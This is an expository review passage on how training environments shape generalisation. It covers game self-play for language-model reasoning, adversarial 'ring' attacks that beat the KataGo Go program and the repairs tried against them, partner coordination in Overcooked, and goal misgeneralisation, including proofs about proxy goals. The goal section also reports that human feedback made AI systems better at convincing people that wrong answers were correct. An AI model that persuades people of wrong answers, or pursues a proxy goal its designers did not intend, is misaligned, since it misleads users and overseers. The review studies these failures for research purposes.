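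### Generating more games

If training on a few games teaches too many game-specific habits, using more games should help, because a habit that wins in one game may lose in another. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to invent two-player games based on the three in SPIRAL. In some of the new board games, a player who completes a line or a square loses. In some of the card games, the winner is the player whose total is closest to a target, or whose total leaves the larger remainder after division.

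Fixed code handled the rewards and hidden cards, and GPT-5 wrote only the rules that made each game different. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game where the two versions gave different results. When the researchers deliberately swapped the winner and loser throughout a game, only this check caught the error, because the game still ran without errors and had one winner and one loser.

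GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 were admitted to the collection. With the original three, these made 29 families. Changes to the rules, board sizes and symbols produced 336 variants.

Training had two stages. Qwen3-32B, the teacher, first played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller models then improved through their own self-play. Li and colleagues compared this with imitating the same teacher, for the same amount of text, on SPIRAL's three games and on ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic, and spatial reasoning and tracking:

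| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 45.5 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 43.1 |
| Imitation on non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 42.7 |
| Imitation on the larger set of games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 47.9 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 48.8 |

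### Where the gains come from

For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating a stronger model on the larger set of games added 17.0 points. Imitating the same teacher on non-game problems added 15.3, about nine tenths as much. With SPIRAL's three games, the gain was 0.2 points smaller than with the non-game problems and 1.9 points smaller than with the larger set. Self-play then added another 2.4 points. In this experiment, most of the gain came from learning from a stronger model's reasoning. Using games instead of other problems made almost no difference, and the choice of games had a small effect.

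The non-game problems were a demanding comparison because they came from eight datasets with known answers, and the researchers kept only the teacher's correct solutions. About 43% of the problems were competition mathematics, yet Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher in mathematics after training on the larger set of games (45.7) than after training on these problems (40.6). Games that work about as well as such data are useful in practice because nobody has to supply the answers.

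Li and colleagues think the larger set of games led to better mathematics scores than the three original games because many of the new card and negotiation games involve arithmetic. This would explain why, on Qwen3-4B-Base, the advantage was 6.1 points in mathematics while logic and spatial scores fell slightly. It would also make the transfer less remote than it first appears, since the model would have practised arithmetic in the games and then used it in a mathematics test. Training without the arithmetic games would be a good test of this explanation.

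In another control, the smaller models imitated the teacher's moves without its reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base then averaged 28.8, far below its starting score of 45.5. It had learned to answer immediately, and 99.9% of its responses gave an answer within the first few words. Because this training suppressed reasoning that the model could already do, the difference between 28.8 and 62.5 overstates the benefit of the teacher's reasoning. The other three models often answered benchmark questions in the format of a game move. These results support the idea that skills transfer through written reasoning, and they also show that training on moves alone can seriously harm performance on other tasks.

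Mistral-Nemo didn't follow the pattern of the other models. Its score was 5.8 points higher after training on non-game problems than after training on the larger set of games, and SPIRAL's three games left it slightly worse than before. On a test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 32.2 to 20.1 after imitation on the larger set. It did learn from the teacher's reasoning about non-game problems, so the difficulty was in learning from games, but Li and colleagues don't identify the cause. The larger set still led to a score 5.2 points higher than SPIRAL's three games did, the widest gap on any of the models, even though Mistral-Nemo benefited least from games.

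### More games or more play?

The larger set could have done better because it contained more games or because its games were better. To test the effect of the number of games, Li and colleagues varied how many game families the records came from while keeping the number of records fixed. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23. Most of the gain came early, and the largest step was between four and eight families. When they instead varied the number of records across all 29 families, the score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 by about 1,000 records and then stayed flat.

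Four randomly chosen families therefore did no better than SPIRAL's three games, which had reached 60.6. The two experiments may have used different amounts of data, but this suggests that the larger set did better because it was more varied, not because GPT-5's games were individually better. This fits the evidence from non-game environments that new kinds of problem help more than further practice on old ones. The score for 23 families was a point higher than the score for all 29 in the main comparison, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

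Training on a greater variety of games also leads to fewer draws in self-play. Once both sides play Tic-Tac-Toe well, they always draw, so the result no longer shows which moves were good. On SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from around 10% to between 25% and 31% during training. On the larger set, it ended between 5% and 15%.

However, having hundreds of variants creates a problem for SPIRAL's method of subtracting an average. The model meets each variant only a few times, so it never builds up a reliable average. Li and colleagues combine the results of the current batch with a prediction based on similar games:

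baseline = (K × m + 4 × p) / (K + 4)

Here m is the average result of the K other attempts at the same game from the same seat, and p is the prediction. If four other attempts average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, so a win counts as 0.7 before a further adjustment for how strong the position was. With SPIRAL's original method, self-play on the larger set raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score only from 62.5 to 62.7, and the score was below its starting level for much of training. A wider training distribution therefore did little to help self-play until the learning method was suited to it.

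Even with the new method, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points across the four models. The comparison also favours self-play, because the researchers selected a checkpoint from each self-play run but used the final version from each imitation run. This selection could account for the smallest gains, but it's less likely to explain the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base, which stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint they tested.

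This evidence supports training on games more than it supports self-play in particular. SPIRAL is a stronger challenge to Sutskever's remark because its models learned only from their own games and still improved at mathematics. But Sutskever was talking about generally useful skills, and these results come from exam-style tests of models with at most about 12 billion parameters.

### Did the models already have the skill?

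The main objection to these results is that researchers obtained most of them on Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when they received random rewards. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so training must have made the models do something they could already do more often. A Qwen model's improvement after playing poker may therefore be weak evidence that poker taught it anything.

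Liu and colleagues reply that an unreliable reward was not enough, because training against a random opponent did not help. But a random opponent does not make the reward random, because good moves still win more often than bad ones. A closer test would keep the self-play games but decide each winner by tossing a coin.

Xie and colleagues ran that kind of test on Snake. They kept the positions and prompts but chose the "correct" moves at random. After this training, the model averaged 49.4 on mathematics, geometry and block scenes, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 after training with the real answers. For Snake, at least, the improvement depended on a correct reward. This doesn't settle whether the model learned something new, since a correct reward can also bring out an existing skill.

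Models already trained to reason gain much less, as one would expect if games mostly bring out existing skill. SPIRAL improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already had such training, only from 60.4 to 61.8. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained specialised networks by self-play on four board games, then turned the networks' analysis of each position into text, including the best move, an alternative and a likely reply. The language model wrote its own answers, and training made them more like what a copy of the model would write if it could see this analysis.

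This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. The average for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode barely changed, from 74.9 to 75.0. Molfetta and colleagues describe that model as close to its ceiling, but it was still missing a quarter of the marks. When they replaced the networks with a simple rule-based bot, Qwen3-4B-Base still reached 33.9, so most of its improvement didn't depend on the expert play that self-play had produced.

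The results outside the Qwen family are mixed. This table includes only the parts of each experiment that used self-play, or the analysis of networks trained by it:

| Source | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, after imitation | 65.1 | 65.4 |
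| Li and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo, after imitation | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.2 |

Octothinker is the only one with a large gain. It is a Llama model that other researchers had trained further on mathematical text, so its result fits the evidence that earlier training determines how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. GLM-4-9B did gain 10.8 points by imitating the teacher on the larger set of games. Random rewards can't explain that gain, because imitation uses no rewards. But GLM-4-9B was imitating a Qwen model's reasoning, and it could have gained 7.5 of those points from non-game problems.

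Training by Molfetta and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B better at board games but not at mathematics. Its rate of legal moves in unfamiliar games rose from 90% to 100% and its win rate from 45% to 50%, while its mathematics average fell slightly.

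## Does self-play prepare an agent for opponents and partners it has not met?

In self-play, an agent meets only the positions that it and its copies bring about. A new player can lead the game to different positions, even though the rules and the board stay the same, so the agent's skills may not carry over to new players even within the same game.

### How self-play can cycle or leave gaps

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. Against a copy of this learner, paper averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.4, so training moves both copies towards paper. Once they mostly play paper, scissors does best, and once they mostly play scissors, rock does best, so the learner keeps changing without improving. It averages 0 against its copy throughout, so the problem can't be seen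 in its training score, but a new opponent who knew its current habit could beat it most of the time.

A common remedy is to keep the earlier versions and train against all of them. Over a full cycle, those versions together play each move about a third of the time, and no move has an advantage against that mixture. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

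Training against old versions of itself doesn't prepare an agent for moves that none of them tried. In rock-paper-scissors, if no copy has played scissors, every copy settles on paper, because paper beats rock and draws with itself. A new opponent who plays scissors then wins every time. With only three moves, a little random exploration would soon discover scissors. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so self-play can reach only a tiny fraction of them, mostly those that arise when both players share the learner's style.

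### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind tried to address both problems with AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player controls hundreds of units in real time. According to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), ordinary self-play had not been enough to produce strong agents for the game. AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league of varied opponents.

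*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three types of agent in the league. Main agents played against themselves and everyone else, and one of them would become the final player. Main exploiters played only against current and past main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The league chose many of the pairings by win rate instead of at random. Each time an exploiter added a new opponent to the league, it restarted from the agent that had imitated people, which kept the opponents varied. Choosing opponents this way is much like choosing maze levels by where the learner fails.

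AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). The league ran for 14 days, and each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of self-play that using three types of agent makes training much more expensive. AlphaStar's ranking shows that it did very well against people playing to win in the usual way, but not that the exploiters had found every weakness. Testing that would require an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished agent.

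### A superhuman Go program loses to a weak player

Wang and colleagues trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by ordinary self-play. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

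The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker against this protected version.

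The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

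The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong human players, but the attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. These results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Earlier research had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

People can also carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always be enough for a human professional to win. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading programs besides KataGo.

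KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Its strong play in ordinary games had not revealed the weakness, and a hidden weakness is worse for a designer who wants to predict behaviour than a low score would have been.

### Three attempts at a repair

Adding the missing positions to training protected KataGo from the original attacker but not from a retrained one. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

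*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair. By then, online players had found more kinds of ring, and the developers had raised the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker never beat the repaired program, but further training, with only 8% as much computing as the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. An attacker that built bigger, longer rings won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

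Another attacker led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing, a weakness unrelated to rings. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often against deeper search.

The second repair was nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all the attackers it had practised against, but the next attacker won up to 90% of games against it, and 42% at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute and without seeing any of the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits. It won only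 4% at 4,096 visits, so the rounds had given KataGo some protection.

For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a new program with a transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. They made the change because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

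This makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent of equal strength that evaluates positions the same way may never exploit a program's errors about which groups are safe. The researchers can't rule out a more general fault in deep learning, because both kinds of program were deep networks trained by self-play.

The first two repairs made attacks harder. The original KataGo lost 82% of games even at a million visits, while the repaired versions lost about half at a much smaller search budget. But KataGo didn't learn a general rule about rings. The attacks that succeeded after the nine rounds differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against.

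Nine attackers may provide too little variety, since agents in Procgen needed up to 10,000 levels to generalise. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. In these tests, which ended with the May 2024 version, KataGo could learn to resist any fixed attack with relatively little computing, but training the attacker further always produced an attack that worked.

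### Why a new partner can be harder than a new opponent

In a competitive game, a perfect player does at least as well against an unfamiliar opponent as against a perfect one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a small example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent that expects its opponent to choose the most damaging reply picks the option that guarantees 3 points, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent expects its partner to help it get 8 points, but gets 1 if the partner chooses differently.

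KataGo shows that an agent trained by self-play can be relied on against new opponents only if it has really prepared for the worst of them. Even an agent that plays perfectly with its own copy may do badly with a new partner.

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate. Both get the same reward for each delivery. The researchers trained separate agents for each of five kitchens. Some agents learned by self-play, some within a small population of agents, and some by practising with a model that imitated human players.

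The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second imitation model kept for testing. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup while their partner filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking in the same direction and kept bumping into anyone who didn't.

A study with 60 people found a weaker version of the same pattern. Agents trained with the imitation model did better than both other kinds in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of the two in the rest. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the difference was smaller because people can learn to adapt to an inflexible partner.

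### Adding partners

The agents trained with imitated humans needed recordings of people playing. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit from a wider range of artificial partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. Because each starts from a different random network, they can settle on different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The method keeps three versions of each agent, from before training, about halfway through and the end. A new agent then trains with all 96, which no longer change, so it has to adapt to them.

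The new agent and a model that imitates people averaged 10.6 deliveries per game as a team. The average dropped to 4.7 when the researchers left the untrained and half-trained partners out of the agent's training. The number of separately trained partners mattered less. With only four, each in an untrained, half-trained and fully trained version, the average was 8.4, so 12 partners of mixed ability were much better for training than 32 experts. Increasing the number of separately trained partners from 32 to 128 added almost nothing. The reason may be that experts all keep the kitchen in a similar, efficient state, whereas a beginner leaves plates and soup in odd places.

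In a study with 114 people, participants made more deliveries when teamed with these agents than with agents trained through self-play, as part of a population, or with imitations of human players. Participants also preferred these agents as partners. These agents used the two pots about equally often, as people did, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

All 96 partners learned from the same reward, so the pool can include unskilled cooks but none with different goals. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners for people who have other aims. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) introduced kitchens with tomatoes as well as onions, which make this problem worse. If the two cooks don't agree on an ingredient, they may make a mixed soup that earns no reward.

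### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar positions?

An agent could do badly with a new partner because their habits clash, or because the partner leads it into positions it has never practised. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested it in *OvercookedV2* by putting agents in unfamiliar positions while keeping their partners familiar.

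They trained ten agents separately, and at intervals paired them with one another to collect the positions that came up. Each agent then continued with self-play, but its games began from these positions. No agent ever trained with another, so they had no chance to agree on shared habits. The table gives average scores, where a stranger is one of the other nine agents:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with own copy | Ordinary self-play, with a stranger | Self-play from collected positions, with a stranger |
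|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the three kitchens where agents performed worse with unfamiliar partners, changing only the starting positions recovered most of the lost performance. This is unusually clear evidence for the effect of training situations, because the reward, the network and the amount of training stayed the same. It also suggests why beginners were such useful training partners for Strouse and colleagues.

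### Varying the kitchen instead

If unfamiliar positions are the main problem, a designer could produce more of them by varying the kitchen rather than the partner. Carroll and colleagues proposed this experiment in 2019. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) carried it out with a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens. The generator takes the walls of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, ingredients, plates and delivery points at random. A single agent trained with a copy of itself in these kitchens, and the researchers excluded the five standard versions from its training.

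The first test of the idea used a simpler game in which two players have to reach different green squares. Ordinary self-play agents settle on a rule such as "red goes up", which fails with a partner that has learned the opposite. An agent trained on varied layouts scored 0.931 with partners it had not met, on a layout it had never seen, where a perfect player would score 0.955. Adding a second pair of target squares, which created more ways to succeed, lowered the score to 0.404. That was still higher than the scores for fictitious co-play (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083), even though both had trained on the test layout.

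In *Overcooked*, the agent trained on varied kitchens averaged a score of about 131 with partners it had not met in the five standard kitchens. This beat the agents that had trained in those kitchens, including those trained with fictitious co-play. On 100 new kitchens from the generator, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero. This is unsurprising, since each had practised in only one kitchen, but it shows that training with many partners had taught them to cope with new partners and not with new layouts.

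Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play in two of the standard kitchens. Teams with the agent trained on varied kitchens did better than teams with self-play or fictitious co-play agents, but worse than teams with E3T, an agent that had practised in the test kitchen with a partner that sometimes acted at random. People still rated the agent trained on varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. The researchers suggest that getting out of the way is a habit that works in almost any kitchen, though it sometimes means fewer deliveries.

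More variety was not always better. When Jha and colleagues combined varied kitchens with E3T's erratic partners, the agent's score with new partners in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. Training had become noisier, and the agent might have needed a larger network or more time. The agent's design also mattered, since agents without a memory of earlier steps failed to learn from the varied kitchens at all.

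### Levels and co-players varied separately

The *Overcooked* experiments do not show whether levels or co-players matter more in other games. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) varied levels and co-players separately in four games. These were *Overcooked*, a version of capture the flag, a game in which six players harvest apples that grow back only if the players leave some unpicked, and a game in which eight players cross a crowded grid without colliding.

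In the first experiment, they trained self-play agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. The generalisation gap shrank in every game and was close to zero at about 1,000 levels. This was partly because scores on the training levels fell slightly, but scores on the new levels also generally rose.

The second experiment used only one training level and varied the number of agents that trained together from one to eight, or to sixteen in capture the flag. Larger groups were more varied in all four games, based on an estimate of how often two agents from the same group would choose different actions in the same situation. They also produced better players in *Overcooked* and capture the flag, with most of the improvement coming from the first few additional agents. In the other two games, group size had no detectable effect on performance.

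McKee and colleagues don't explain this split. Perhaps a group of six or eight produces enough varied situations even when all its members are copies of the same agent. More varied behaviour among co-players helps only if it creates situations the agent needs to practise, and a designer can't tell from the number of co-players whether it will.

### When wider coverage is not enough

In the standard kitchens, both cooks can see everything, so an agent that can handle any position can usually work with any reasonable partner. Gessler and colleagues also built harder kitchens where only one cook can see which soup to make. In self-play, the agents invent private signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter, which a new partner has no way of understanding.

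In one of these kitchens, where wrong deliveries lose points, self-play agents averaged 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with strangers. Training from collected positions raised the score with strangers only to −55. Agents trained with fictitious co-play averaged 6 with strangers but only 35 with copies of themselves, so their small gap mostly reflects poor play in general. No fixed signal can work with every partner in this kitchen, so the two cooks have to work out a code during the game from what they learn with each successful delivery. None of the methods taught them to do this reliably.

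Wider training changed behaviour a great deal in the ordinary kitchens, while each repair in Go left other weaknesses. The tests were also very different. A stranger in *Overcooked* may be awkward or slow but still wants the soup delivered, whereas the attackers in Go trained against the finished program solely to beat it. The *Overcooked* agents never faced anyone like that, so their good scores with strangers don't rule out weaknesses as serious as KataGo's.

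## Does the choice of situations decide which goal is learned?

KataGo was still playing to win when it lost its rings of stones, and the self-play cooks were still making soup when they got in a new partner's way. Both failed because they lacked skill in the new situation. An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal its designer didn't want, and making that agent more skilful would not help.

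### Failures of skill and failures of aim

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from other failures to generalise, using the example of a maze in which the start and the goal never move during training. One policy might memorise the sequence of moves and get stuck when it starts somewhere else. Another might learn to navigate the maze, but always to the goal's old position. Both score badly when the designer moves the start and the goal, but only the second is a case of goal misgeneralisation, because that policy can still navigate.

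"Goal" here refers only to how the agent behaves, not to what happens inside it. Langosco and colleagues test whether a policy's behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. If the goal explanation fits better but the reward is low, they count the behaviour as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy heading for the old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for the policy that got stuck. The calculation becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, so in practice researchers propose a plausible proxy goal and check whether it predicts what the agent does.

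Langosco and colleagues consider learning the wrong goal more dangerous than lacking the necessary skill. An unskilled agent may cause accidents, but a skilful agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a goal that is a poor proxy for what they want. In one of its examples of misspecification, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent can learn to pursue something else even when the reward is right in every training level.

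### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun with the coin at the far right of every level, as in OpenAI's original experiments, and tested them with the coin in a random place they could reach. The agents still dodged the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

The researchers also made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent's value function gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different proxies from the same levels.

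A test score can easily hide this kind of failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* with the coin at the right, and it collected the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin was somewhere else. This is weak evidence that the agent had learned to look for coins, because a policy that only ever moved or jumped to the right collected 55.5%, since many coins were on its way.

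Those 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position relative to the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Placing it randomly in a larger share of levels made them even more likely to do so.

This is the strongest evidence that a designer can steer generalisation by choosing situations. The reward rule, the learner and 98% of the levels stayed the same. In those levels, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the agent had no need to change its behaviour there. Changing the other 2% changed which goal the agent pursued when the two required different actions.

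However, the researchers knew which feature to vary, and the 2% of training levels with randomly placed coins were the same kind as the test levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is more impressive because its agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and then found coins anywhere in the level.

Varying the target's position in training doesn't always correct the learned goal so easily. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer always worked.

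### How rare can the revealing levels be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied mathematically how an agent could keep a proxy goal that sometimes fails in training. The proxy goal is a second reward function, never used in training, that rewards much the same behaviour as the intended one in most training levels but very different behaviour in some new levels.

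A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level, however long, cannot discourage pursuing the proxy. A level is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the maximum on the intended goal. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

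Real training stops at a policy that is nearly optimal, so the theorems allow a shortfall of ε. Let V(π, Λ) be the average score of policy π for the intended goal over a distribution of levels Λ, with scores between 0 and 1. Let V*(Λ) be the best possible average. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average score. If α ≤ ε, then there is a policy π with

V(π, training) ≥ V*(training) − ε

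that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where

V(π, deployment) < V*(deployment) − βC

If distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy can pursue the proxy goal everywhere and still count as nearly optimal. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. How likely this is depends on the learner's inductive bias.

The second theorem concerns training that minimises the largest regret in any level. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has no regret anywhere, so a policy within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. It follows that

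V(π, deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − ε

for any mixture of the same levels in deployment. The proof is short, because an average of regrets can't be greater than the largest one.

Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is in the top left corner 99% of the time, so α is 1%, and suppose ε is 2%. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and loses 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere. Its average loss in training is

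0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

which is within the permitted 0.02, so the policy passes. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the same policy loses 1 every time.

Suppose an adversary chooses the training levels to maximise regret. It uses only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, which raises the policy's average training loss from 0.01 to 1. A policy that passes this test loses at most 0.02 on average, wherever the cheese is in deployment.

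Raising α a little above ε would rule out a policy that always follows the proxy, but not one that sometimes follows it. In ordinary training, the average loss over the distinguishing levels can be as large as ε/α. With ε at 2%, this maximum is 0.67 when α is 3% and still 0.2 when α is 10%.

The figures for CoinRun suggest that training can be more precise than in this example. If an agent that always runs right misses about 45% of randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' simple policy did, it loses only about 0.9% of its reward when the coin is moved in 2% of levels. That loss was evidently enough to change what the agents learned.

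The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't tell which level it is in. Some regret then remains however long it trains, as in the two mazes that look identical at a fork. An objective that considers only the largest regret doesn't reward reducing smaller regrets in other levels, including those that would expose a proxy goal. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that keeps improving the agent in those other levels when learning would otherwise stall.

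### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated mazes on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and tested every agent on levels from a generator that produces mostly distinguishing ones. The last column shows roughly what share of such levels domain randomisation needed before its agents generalised as intended:

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
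|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they were still skilled but had learned the wrong goal. The 2% figure from CoinRun is clearly not a general rule.

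The regret-based methods were ACCEL and the version of prioritised level replay that learns only from replayed levels. Both usually picked distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, and both succeeded with smaller shares of these levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when α was 1%, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL did best when it had exact regret scores, generalising well in all three worlds at every positive α tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

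Training for longer was a poor substitute for choosing levels better. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the training distribution (α = 0.1%), domain randomisation gradually overcame the proxy goal if training continued past 200 million steps. When these levels were rarer still, it performed worse even after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

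Choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest did not work either. The adversary stored mostly mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

Calculating exact regret required a program that could solve each level. For Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 orders of collecting the objects. Without such a program, the methods estimated regret as the highest score achieved in a level minus the agent's current average. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation.

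The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the regret estimates for those levels were too low. Suppose the best possible score in such a level is 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 and now averages 1. The estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2. The adversary therefore passed over the levels that would have exposed the proxy goal, and ACCEL seems to have made the bias worse by copying and editing levels with high estimated regret.

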